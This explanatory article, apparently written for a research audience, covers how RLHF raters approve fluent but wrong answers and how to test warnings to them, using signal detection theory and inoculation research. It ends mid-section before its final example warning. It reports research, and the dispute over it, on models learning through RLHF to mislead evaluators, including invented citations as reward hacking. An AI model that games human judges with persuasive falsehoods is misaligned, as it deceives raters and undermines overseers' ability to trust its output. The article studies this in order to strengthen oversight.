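# Warning human raters about persuasive wrong answers from AI models

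## Why raters approve confident wrong answers

Companies that build AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people called raters to judge the models' answers. The companies use these judgements to measure how good a model is and to train it further. Raters tend to approve wrong answers that are fluent, assertive, detailed and full of citations. A model trained on such approvals can learn to produce more answers of this kind.

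One proposed remedy is to warn raters, before they start judging, that persuasive answers may be wrong. The proposal borrows from inoculation theory, a line of persuasion research that prepares people for misleading arguments by first showing them weakened examples. Most of the evidence on such warnings comes from other groups, such as news readers, chatbot users and jurors, so we need to check how far each finding applies to raters.

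### From a judgement to a trained model

The standard way to train a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, a model first writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the one they prefer. The developer stores these choices as preference data.

Paying a person to judge every answer that a model writes during training would cost too much. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the raters. It takes a question and an answer and returns a score. In the usual formulation, the gap between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other:

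P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If raters chose a polished wrong answer over a plain correct one in 70% of comparisons, the best-fitting scores would put the wrong answer about 0.85 above the correct one.

In the last step, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Raters don't have to see any of these answers. If their earlier choices favoured invented statistics, answers containing them now score highly. A rater's approval of a wrong answer is recorded in the same way as approval of a sound one, and no later step distinguishes them.

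*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as two substitutions. Developers want correct answers, which experts without a time limit could identify at great expense. They instead collect verdicts from individual people working under time limits, then train on an automatic imitation of those verdicts, which inherits the raters' weaknesses. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on such a substitute while doing worse at the real goal. Invented citations fit this definition, according to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026). Nobody can tell real references from invented ones without looking them up, and developers who collect preferences usually skip that step because it is too expensive.

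### A demonstration and its critics

Wen and colleagues also tried to observe the process directly. They trained two small language models, old by 2026 standards, on tasks whose correct answers they already knew, and asked people to judge the output from before and after RLHF. One task came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model chose between two options and argued for its choice. The other task came from APPS, a set of programming problems, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with its problem.

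The team hired 35 people for QuALITY through the freelancing site Upwork. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students, and they had up to three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Their pay, screening and time pressure were close to those of working raters, but their verdicts were used to measure the models, not to train them.

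RLHF made the models more convincing but barely improved their accuracy. The most important figure here is the false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that people approve. On QuALITY, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one built on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. On APPS, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The abstract's increases of 24.1% for QuALITY, with the task-specific reward model, and 18.3% for APPS are in percentage points. The relative increases are both about 60%.

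Evaluators made more errors after the model's training even though they were no less careful. The QuALITY evaluators used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). The rise was widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators making more errors after training, depending on the setting. The team had dismissed ten of its first 45 QuALITY recruits for low accuracy, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model, so an unscreened group might have done worse.

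The evaluators' comments give some idea of how wrong answers changed after RLHF. Before it, the arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they argued consistently for one side, and their fabricated evidence looked relevant. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests. One wrong program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

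How much of this would happen in ordinary training is now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) checked the code and found that the QuALITY reward models never saw the story the questions were about. The model being trained saw only a short opening section. Using GPT-4o as the judge, they estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. A model cannot learn to answer correctly without that information, and a reward model that has not seen the story can only reward an argument for sounding good.

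Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They restored the full story, used a newer base model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing but the hacking did not return, so the missing text cannot fully explain it. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the human study. Cuts also affected about a third of the programming problems, but in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on APPS.

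In the forum version, the original team replies that popular training software often truncates text. They add that withholding the story imitates the position of real raters, who don't have time to check every answer against a long article. This describes many raters fairly, but it is a weaker defence of the claim that standard RLHF produces the effect, because, as the critics point out, the original paper never mentioned the missing text.

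The human verdicts still stand. People with a few minutes per answer approved far more of the wrong answers that came out of training, and the critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. These experiments don't show how large the effect is in a commercial system. The corrected run also suggests that the danger lies with judges who cannot check answers, because persuasion can win their approval, whereas accuracy works much better with judges who can check.

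### Which cues move people

A presentation cue is a feature of how an answer is presented, such as its wording, length or citations, not whether it is correct. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) list citations, structured responses, assertive phrasing and a confident tone among the features that make a model seem like an expert. They add that people short of time or mental capacity tend to accept an answer without verifying it. Experiments that vary one cue at a time have produced more mixed results.

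In the most informative of these studies, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but nobody told the participants this. Some responses contained only the answer, and others added an explanation, clickable sources or both. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. Agreement with correct answers corresponds to a rater's hit rate, the share of correct answers that the rater approves, and agreement with wrong answers corresponds to the false approval rate.

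| Form of the response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The high figures for bare wrong answers are partly due to the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible from the start. The comparisons down each column are more informative, and they show that an explanation raised agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each response justified its answer. When responses had an explanation but no sources, these ratings averaged 5.52 for correct answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so they gave no indication of whether an answer was true.

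People who grade answers as their main task are similarly swayed by detail. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had three evaluators mark responses from four chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators valued dense answers with many references even when the references were poor, and they faulted a clear and complete answer for being too brief. They also blurred criteria that the marking forms kept separate, for instance treating correctness as a matter of depth. The study was small and qualitative, and its evaluators belonged to the research team, so it cannot show how common the habit is. Its results suggest that a detailed marking form, which many rating projects use, may not be enough to stop style from influencing judgements of accuracy.

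The two studies seem to disagree about citations. Oliveira's evaluators gave credit for references regardless of quality, while in Kim's experiment sources without an explanation cut agreement with wrong answers by ten points. The most likely reason is that Kim's sources were real and mostly accurate, so a participant who opened one had a good chance of finding the right answer. When Theta was wrong and sources were provided, participants who clicked got the question right 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for those who did not, although people who click may be more careful. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. Sources also made participants more confident in their final answers, including on questions where Theta was wrong. A citation therefore gives raters something to check, but also a reason to feel sure if they don't check it. Fabricated citations like those that fooled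 Wen's evaluators give raters a reason to feel sure without a real source to check.

Contradictions in an explanation help raters spot wrong answers. Three of Kim's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million. Participants still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not. The contradictions arose naturally rather than being inserted for the experiment, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. In Wen's experiment, RLHF made the arguments for wrong answers more consistent, so raters had fewer contradictions to notice.

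Confident wording alone can lead people to rely on an answer, and not only in English. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 people bilingual in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Participants saw a difficult trivia question and only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. In a separate test of GPT-4o, about 15% of the model's strongly worded answers were wrong.

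Participants never saw a complete answer, so the study measures the effect of a phrase on its own, whereas a rater usually has more to go on. Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely even more on plain statements, with no marker of certainty, than on emphatic ones. A rater warned only about phrases such as "I am certain" would therefore miss the most trusted kind of wrong answer.

### The proposed warning

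A warning is a notice, given before judging, that persuasive answers may be wrong. A simple one might read: "Some of the answers you are about to see are wrong even though they sound confident and cite sources, so check the claim itself before you approve it." Inoculation goes further and adds a weakened example of a misleading answer, with an explanation of what is wrong with it. ("Inoculation prompting", despite the name, is a different thing: a technique for training models, not for preparing people.)

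Such a notice might help raters judge better, so that they approve fewer wrong answers and just as many correct ones. Or it might make them distrustful, so that they reject confident-sounding answers more often, correct or not. The false approval rate falls in both cases, so it cannot be used alone to tell which has happened.

The programmers in Wen's study approved 47.9% of the wrong programs written after RLHF. If a warning led them to reject, at random, a third of the programs they would otherwise have approved, their false approval rate would drop to about 32%. But they would also approve a third fewer correct programs, and they would be no better at telling working programs from broken ones. Psychologists call this ability discrimination and measure it separately from response bias, which here is the overall tendency to approve or reject. The difference also matters for training, because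 a reward model trained on verdicts that are only more distrustful could learn to mark down confident wording whether or not the answer is right.

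## How to tell better judgement from general distrust

To tell whether a warning has improved raters' judgement or only made them distrustful, researchers must count approvals of correct answers as well as wrong ones. They can then use signal detection theory to separate discrimination (how well raters tell correct answers from wrong ones) from response bias (their general tendency to approve or reject answers). Engineers devised the theory in the 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists have since applied it to medical diagnosis, memory, jury verdicts and belief in news.

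### Discrimination and response bias

In this theory, a rater who reads an answer forms an impression of how likely it is to be right, on a scale from implausible to convincing. Correct answers score higher on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap because some wrong answers are convincing and some correct ones look doubtful. The rater approves every answer above a cut-off, which psychologists call the criterion.

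A rater's approvals therefore depend on how much the two groups overlap and on how strict the rater's criterion is. With a stricter criterion, the rater approves fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out that the hit rate can rise while the false alarm rate falls only if the overlap shrinks. The overlap shrinks when a rater learns more about the answers, for instance by opening a cited source or testing a program. A warning could therefore improve raters' judgement if it leads them to check answers, but if it only makes them wary, they apply a stricter criterion without judging any better.

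Two formulas turn this picture into numbers, with H for the hit rate and F for the false approval rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.85) is about 1.04 and z(0.30) is about −0.52. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures discrimination, which is the distance between the average correct answer and the average wrong answer on the rater's scale. A d′ of 0 means the rater cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones. The second, c, measures response bias, which is how far the criterion lies from the midpoint between those two averages. Negative values of c mean a readiness to approve, and positive values a readiness to reject.

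Not all published studies use these terms in the same way. Stanislaw and Todorov note that in lie detection and industrial inspection, the "signal" is the lie or the faulty item, so catching it counts as a hit. Some misinformation studies also count spotting a false item as a hit. Subtracting each rate from 1 converts it to the terms used here. A 50% rate of catching wrong answers becomes a 50% false approval rate, and a 15% rate of marking correct answers as wrong becomes an 85% hit rate. The value of d′ stays the same, but c changes sign. Some authors also leave the minus sign out of the formula for c, so a positive value can mean either greater suspicion or greater trust, depending on the paper.

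### A worked example

This table uses invented figures to compare unwarned raters with two groups that a warning might produce, one that is only more distrustful and one that judges better. Accuracy is the share of all answers, correct and wrong, that raters classify properly.

| Raters | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy if half the answers are correct | Accuracy if four-fifths are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
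| Unwarned | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.04 | −0.52 | 67.5% | 78% |
| Warned, more distrustful | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.00 | 70% | 70% |
| Warned, judging better | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.56 | −0.26 | 77.5% | 82% |

Both warned groups approve 30% of the wrong answers, down from 50%. But the distrustful raters also reject 30% of the correct answers, up from 15%, and their d′ has barely changed. If a trial reported only the drop in approved wrong answers, the two groups would look equally successful.

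Simpler measures can still make distrust look like better judgement. Subtracting F from H gives 0.35 for the unwarned raters and 0.40 for the distrustful ones, which looks like a small gain in ability. If four-fifths of all answers are correct, the share of approved answers that are correct also rises, from 87% to 90%. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the hit rate, the false alarm rate, the difference between them and the percentage of correct responses all mix discrimination with bias.

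A change in c also doesn't prove that a warning has only created distrust. In the last row, c rises from −0.52 to −0.26, although these raters approve as many correct answers as before. They have become better at recognising wrong answers, which moves the midpoint from which c is measured. The two measures need to be read together, alongside H and F.

The distrustful raters in the table consistently demand more evidence for every answer. Rejecting answers at random would be worse. If the unwarned raters randomly rejected a third of the answers they would otherwise approve, as in the earlier example of the programmers, their H would fall to 0.57 and their F to 0.33, and d′ would drop from 1.04 to about 0.60. A warning that leaves raters anxious without telling them what to look for could therefore make them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as less likely to approve answers.

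Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, note that measured bias can shift even if people keep the same criterion. Everything they read may seem less believable, so more of it falls below the same cut-off. The approvals are the same either way, so the distinction matters less to a developer who wants usable judgements than whether d′ has changed.

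### When distrust pays

The accuracy columns show that the effect of distrust depends on the mix of answers. When half the answers are correct, distrust raises accuracy from 67.5% to 70%. When four-fifths are correct, the same distrust lowers raters' accuracy from 78% to 70%, because the extra correct answers they reject outnumber the extra wrong answers they catch. A warning could therefore improve accuracy in a trial with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers but reduce it in raters' ordinary work, if most answers there are correct.

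The best criterion also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with breast cancer screening. A strict criterion might find 80 of every 100 cancers and raise a false alarm for 20 of every 100 healthy women. A more lenient one might find 95 cancers but raise 50 false alarms. The ability to tell the two groups apart is the same in both cases, so choosing the better criterion requires weighing the benefits of finding more cancers against the harms of more false alarms.

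For raters the rule works like this. If wrongly approving an answer costs as much as wrongly rejecting one, a rater should approve whatever is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong approval costs four times as much, the rater should approve only answers with more than an 80% chance of being right. Under the standard assumptions for d′, the best value of c is

c = (1/d′) × ln[k × (1 − s)/s]

where s is the share of answers that are correct, and k is the cost of approving a wrong answer divided by the cost of rejecting a correct one. With half the answers correct and equal costs, the best c is 0, which is where the distrustful raters ended up. With four-fifths correct and equal costs it falls to about −1.3. A rater there would approve 97% of correct answers and 79% of wrong ones, for an accuracy of nearly 82%. Few developers would want that rater, which suggests that they don't regard the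 two errors as equally costly.

If a wrong approval is four times as bad as a wrong rejection, the best c returns to 0 even when four-fifths of the answers are correct. In the invented example with that mix, distrust helps once a wrong approval is more than three times as bad as a wrong rejection. So a warning that only makes raters stricter can sometimes help. But strictness is a poor reason to adopt a warning, because a developer can get stricter approvals by other means. If raters give graded scores, the developer can raise the score required for approval and lower it again later. Changing the required score cannot make up for raters who cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones.

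Raters may also infer the share of wrong answers from the warning. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* describes two experiments in which 43 and 39 people tried to detect a stimulus they could barely feel. When the experimenters told them that a stimulus was likely, their criterion for reporting one was on average 0.21 lower than when they were told it was unlikely. Judging a written argument is a very different task, but raters could similarly take a notice that "some of these answers are wrong" as information about how common errors are. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a model in which people set a poor criterion because they misjudge how common each kind of item is, the consequences of errors or how similar the items are. A warning that leads raters to expect many more errors than they will meet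 could cause them to set a poor criterion for the first of these reasons.

### Graded ratings and ROC curves

Many studies ask people to rate an item's reliability, say from 1 to 7, rather than to accept or reject it. Researchers often compare the average ratings of true and false items and treat a wider gap as better judgement, but the gap can widen for other reasons.

*Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) illustrates the problem with an example from the first author's own marking. In Canada, he gave student essays an average of about 70%. After moving to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark, he lowered his average to about 62%. He was giving lower marks to essays he considered equally good.

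They then model people who rate true and false news items on a seven-point scale. In every version of the model the true items lie one standard deviation above the false ones, so the ability to tell them apart is fixed. Only the use of the scale varies:

| How people use the seven-point scale | Average rating of true items minus average rating of false items |
|---|---|
| Evenly, with no bias | 0.997 |
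| More strictly, giving lower ratings overall | 1.184 |
| With no bias, but mostly 1s and 7s | 2.180 |

A warning that only made people stricter would move them from the first row to the second, and a comparison of averages would wrongly suggest that their judgement had improved. A warning that encouraged bold verdicts could more than double the gap without improving anyone's judgement. Higham and colleagues found this problem in real data when they reanalysed an experiment on news readers. The averages pointed to better discernment, but a measure free of bias did not.

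Their remedy is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which uses the order of the ratings and ignores their numerical values. The analyst first counts only a 7 as approval and calculates H and F. Next, 6 and 7 both count as approval, which gives a second pair of rates, and so on down the scale. In the first row of the table, the first four pairs are:

| Ratings that count as approval | H | F |
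|---|---|---|
| 7 only | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 6 or higher | 0.159 | 0.023 |
| 5 or higher | 0.500 | 0.159 |
| 4 or higher | 0.841 | 0.500 |

Plotting H against F for every cut-off gives the curve. Guessing produces a straight diagonal line, and the better a rater's discrimination, the further the curve bows above that line. Greater strictness only moves the points along the curve towards the bottom left. The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer looks better to the rater than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the worked example, the unwarned and distrustful raters would both have an AUC of about 0.77, and the better judges about 0.87.

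The way people use a scale can slightly affect the AUC, because the simplest calculation joins the points with straight lines and so misses a little of the area under a true curve. Across the three versions of Higham's model, the AUC varied by only 0.019, while the difference between averages varied by 1.183.

The other reason to prefer graded ratings is that d′ assumes that impressions of correct answers and of wrong answers each follow a bell curve, and that the two curves are equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov regard equal width as especially doubtful. If the widths differ, d′ changes with response bias.

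In another invented example, raters' impressions of correct answers vary 1.5 times as much as their impressions of wrong ones. The raters start with H at 0.84 and F at 0.50, which gives a d′ of 1.00. If they become stricter and nothing else changes, H might fall to 0.69 and F to 0.23. The formula then gives a d′ of 1.25, an apparent gain of 25% that comes from distrust alone.

An analyst who has only approvals and rejections cannot check whether the curves are equally wide. With graded ratings, the analyst can convert each H and F to its z value and plot the pairs, which should fall on a straight line with a slope of 1 if the widths are equal. A trial of a warning should therefore ask raters for both a verdict and a degree of certainty, for instance on a six-point scale from "certainly wrong" to "certainly correct", with the dividing line between rejection and approval in the middle. The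 AUC then measures discrimination, and the dividing line still gives H and F for the decisions raters would make in practice. If a project can collect only approvals and rejections, d′ and c are still far better than the false approval rate alone, but analysts should be suspicious of a small rise in d′ that comes with a large rise in c.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham use another measure of bias, B″D, that makes no assumption about the shape of the curves:

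B″D = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]

This measure runs from −1 to 1, and positive values mean that raters are inclined to reject answers. In the worked example, the unwarned raters score −0.70 and the distrustful raters score 0.

### Four kinds of test item

A warning about persuasive answers may make raters wary of confident wording in particular, rather than of answers in general, and measures of overall discrimination and overall bias would not reveal this. To detect it, the trial needs test answers of known correctness in four combinations: confident and correct, confident and wrong, hedged and correct, and hedged and wrong.

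Research on belief in news already makes a similar separation. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, distinguish people's ability to tell true from false, their overall readiness to call things true, and their tendency to accept whatever agrees with their own views. For raters, confident wording can take the place of agreeable content. Approval rates in the four cells might then look like this (the figures are again invented):

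| Raters | Confident, correct | Confident, wrong | Hedged, correct | Hedged, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned | 90% | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Distrust everything | 78% | 39% | 62% | 21% |
| Distrust confident answers | 60% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Judge better | 90% | 35% | 80% | 25% |

Averaged over wording, raters who distrust everything and raters who distrust confident answers have identical results, with H at 0.70 and F at 0.30, but their results differ when confident and hedged answers are scored separately. General distrust raises c by about half a standard deviation for both kinds of wording. For raters who distrust confident answers, c rises by more than a full standard deviation for confident answers and is unchanged for hedged ones. These raters now approve hedged wrong answers twice as often as confident wrong ones, reversing the original preference. With better judgement, unlike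 either kind of distrust, approval falls only in the two columns of wrong answers.

The cells must differ only in wording and correctness. If the confident wrong answers cover harder subjects, raters' errors will seem to come from the confident wording when they actually come from the difficulty of the subject. The cleanest method is to write a correct and a wrong answer to each question, each in a confident and a hedged version, with length and citations held constant. Each rater sees only one of the four versions. The instructions must also explain that approving an answer means judging its claim to be true, since some raters may otherwise approve a wrong answer because it is hedged.

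### Running the trial

The trial should randomly assign raters to receive the warning or not. Measuring one group before and after a warning is weaker, because people's habits can drift during a test. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's data include an experiment on Bad News, an online game designed to inoculate players against misinformation. A control group that never played the game still became significantly more sceptical by the later tests. Without that group, the researchers would have attributed the players' whole shift to the game. Unwarned raters should also get a neutral notice of similar length, so that both groups have something to read.

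Both groups need correct answers to judge as well as wrong ones. Higham and colleagues describe an experiment in which viewers of a short video about a manipulative technique became better at identifying it. But every statement in the test was manipulative, so nobody could tell whether the viewers would also have seen manipulation in honest statements.

If the trial also measures raters before the warning, it needs different questions each time, and it must rotate them. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, identify the lack of rotation as a fault in an earlier study of 1,002 Indian adults. Everyone in that study judged headline set A before playing the game and set B afterwards. If set B was easier, people would have seemed to improve even if the game had taught them nothing. Counterbalancing cancels out any difference in difficulty by giving half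 the participants set A first and half set B first. When Seabrooke and colleagues did this with 150 other Indian participants, they found no significant change in discrimination. A rater trial should likewise rotate the four versions of each question so that every version appears equally often in each group.

Items that are too easy cause a different problem, known as a ceiling effect. An early test of Bad News used true headlines that the media had covered widely and false ones that the researchers had made up. Participants rated the true headlines close to the top of the scale before they played. People who know that a headline is true have little reason to doubt it after a warning, so any new suspicion falls on the unfamiliar false items and looks like discernment. In a rater trial, correct answers that everyone recognises would hide the harm from distrust in the same way. Researchers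 can identify these answers in a pilot with unwarned raters, then run the trial with correct answers that a fair number of people reject and wrong answers that a fair number accept.

Easy items and short tests can also produce rates of exactly 0 or 1, where z has no finite value. A rater with a true hit rate of 0.85 has about a one-in-five chance of approving all of ten correct answers. The most common correction adjusts only these extreme rates, but Stanislaw and Todorov report that it may be less satisfactory than the loglinear method. That method adds 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of items, for both correct and wrong answers, before calculating the rates. Ten approvals out of ten then become 10.5 out of 11, or 0.95. Estimates from short tests remain imprecise after this adjustment. With 20 correct and 20 wrong items, the standard error of a single unwarned rater's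 d′ in the worked example is about 0.44, almost as large as the improvement from 1.04 to 1.56. With 50 raters in each group, the standard error of the difference between the group averages falls to about 0.09, before allowing for real differences in ability between raters.

The trial should record how long raters spend on each item. If warned raters judge better but take twice as long, the benefit may come from the extra time, and a developer could get it by relaxing the time limit. If they reject more answers in less time, they may be treating confident wording as a sign of error. Both groups should therefore work under the time limits used in ordinary rating. The mix of correct and wrong answers should also resemble ordinary work, or the trial should include a second mix, since raters may change how readily they reject answers depending on how many errors they find.

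Finally, the researchers should write down what will count as success before the trial, so that they aren't tempted to choose whichever measure makes the warning look best. For example, the warning might pass only if the 95% confidence interval for the gain in discrimination is entirely above zero and the hit rate falls by no more than three percentage points. A higher c with no clear gain in discrimination would count as distrust, unless the interval was too wide to rule out a useful improvement, which would make the result inconclusive.

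The same plan should include the sample size and the grounds for excluding people. Seabrooke and colleagues calculated that they needed 147 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a change of 0.30 standard deviations, and registered a target of 150. They also registered plans to exclude anyone who finished exceptionally fast, reported technical problems or did not complete the game. Nobody met those conditions, but they replaced four people whom the survey software flagged as likely bots, and disclosed that this rule had not been in the plan. Exclusions need particular care in a trial of warnings, because dropping raters who reject nearly everything would remove the clearest evidence that the warning had made people distrustful.

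## What the warning should say

Most of the advice on how to write a warning comes from inoculation theory. A trial can then show whether the warning improved raters' judgement.

### McGuire's experiments

The theory dates from the early 1960s. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, applied it to "cultural truisms", which are beliefs that almost everyone shares and nobody attacks, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He argued that people protect their beliefs by avoiding arguments against them, so they can be very sure of a truism but have no practice in defending it. He compared them to someone raised in a germ-free environment, with no resistance to disease. They need a dose of the opposing argument that is strong enough to stimulate their defences but too weak to overcome them.

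The treatment has two parts. The first is threat, the realisation that a belief is open to attack, which gives people a reason to prepare. The second is refutation, which means stating an opposing argument and explaining what is wrong with it. In one message, McGuire defended the belief that everyone should see a doctor once a year by raising and then answering the objection that so many visits would swamp medical facilities.

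McGuire tested such messages on 168 students, who rated their agreement with four health truisms on a 15-point scale. Agreement averaged 12.44 when they read nothing, 9.94 when they read only an attack on the truism, and 12.16 when they first read a refutation of the arguments used in the attack. But if the attack used new arguments, the refutation gave no protection (9.96). Messages that combined a refutation with arguments for the truism worked almost as well against new arguments (11.25) as against familiar ones (11.51).

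Because the protection failed against new arguments, a warning that refutes one wrong answer may protect raters only against similar errors. In earlier experiments, McGuire had found protection against new arguments when two days or a week passed between the message and the attack. He suspected that people need time to work out a defence. Raters who start judging straight after a warning don't have that time, so the warning probably needs a general method of checking answers as well as an example.

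*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 Dutch students and two truisms, and found the same basic effect. An attack lowered belief by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.22 among those who had read nothing beforehand, and 2.40 among those who had read only supporting arguments. The advantage of inoculation over reading nothing was clear for the truism about education but not for the one about antibiotics.

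### What a bare warning does

A warning can create threat without refuting anything. Compton (2021), in *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory*, describes a typical one, which tells readers that they hold the right position but that others will try to change their minds with strong arguments. He reports that a warning combined with a refutation seems to work better than a warning alone. Once people are concerned enough to prepare, frightening them further doesn't seem to add resistance, and one experiment he describes suggests it can be counterproductive. A warning to raters therefore doesn't need alarming language.

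*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined the results of experiments on warnings without refutations. Warned people generally resisted the message when it arrived, and Wood and Quinn discuss two ways this can happen. People may think up arguments for the view they already hold if the subject matters to them, or they may reject the message without thinking about the subject because they dislike being pushed. Neither response is an impartial check of whether the message is true.

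The timing of the effect also suggests that people can resist persuasion without thinking about the content. *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence* describes an experiment in which people heard a warning either ten minutes before a speech or just before it began. A warning that the speaker meant to persuade them increased resistance in both cases, but a warning about the speech's topic and position did so only after the delay. Suspicion of a speaker's motives can apparently take effect at once, while preparing objections takes time. A bare notice to raters names no topic, so they can't prepare objections, and its most likely effect is to make them suspicious.

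### Choosing a form of inoculation

Issue-based inoculation prepares people for falsehoods about one subject, while technique-based inoculation teaches them to recognise misleading methods used across subjects. *A Practical Guide to Prebunking Misinformation* (Harjani, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the issue-based approach with the claim that 31,000 scientists signed a petition disputing climate science. An issue-based message would warn readers about attempts to cast doubt on the scientific consensus. A technique-based message might explain the false dichotomy, which presents two options as the only ones.

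CREST's *A psychological vaccine against misinformation* describes a video its researchers built on the false dichotomy. The video opens by warning viewers that someone might try to manipulate them, then gives harmless examples of the technique, including one from a Star Wars film. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) developed five short videos of this kind, described in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*.

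According to Harjani and colleagues, issue-based messages probably give people stronger protection on the subject they address, while technique-based messages apply to more subjects. Raters on a general project may see a question about tax law and then one about birds, so nobody can refute the likely errors in advance. A project limited to one field could use issue-based warnings if its models keep making the same mistakes, such as confusing adult and child doses of a medicine.

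Technique-based inoculation has moved some way from McGuire's theory. Fransen and colleagues object that it leaves out a crucial part of his original treatment, which was to strengthen a belief that people already held. They add that people may recognise a message as misleading and still be influenced by it. Supporters of the technique-based approach also tend to measure how well people spot manipulation, whereas a rater has to decide whether an answer is correct, and an answer can be wrong without being manipulative. For example, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026), a field study on Instagram, found that treated users were 21 percentage points better at identifying manipulation in a headline.

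Either kind of inoculation can be passive, where people read or watch an explanation, or active, where they do some of the work themselves, such as writing a refutation or playing a game in which they invent false news. Passive forms take participants less time, cost less to produce, and give every rater the same explanation. Harjani and colleagues expect active forms to have larger and longer-lasting effects because people engage with them more.

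The evidence for active forms is more mixed than that advice suggests. Fransen and colleagues note that McGuire's first experiment found no difference between reading and writing. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) found that a game's effect seemed to fade faster than those of texts and videos. A passive warning is therefore a reasonable starting point for raters, and a project can add exercises later if they prove worth the time.

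### Three warnings for the same task

Suppose raters see a question and one answer, have three minutes to mark the answer correct or wrong, and may use a calculator and the web. The simplest warning would be a bare notice:

> Some of the answers you are about to judge sound confident but are wrong.

A second version names the presentation cues and adds that correct answers have them too:

> Some of the answers you are about to judge are wrong. Both wrong and correct answers may be assertive, long, detailed or full of citations. Approve or reject each answer based on whether its claims are true, not on these features.

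A full inoculation adds a weakened example, a refutation and a check:

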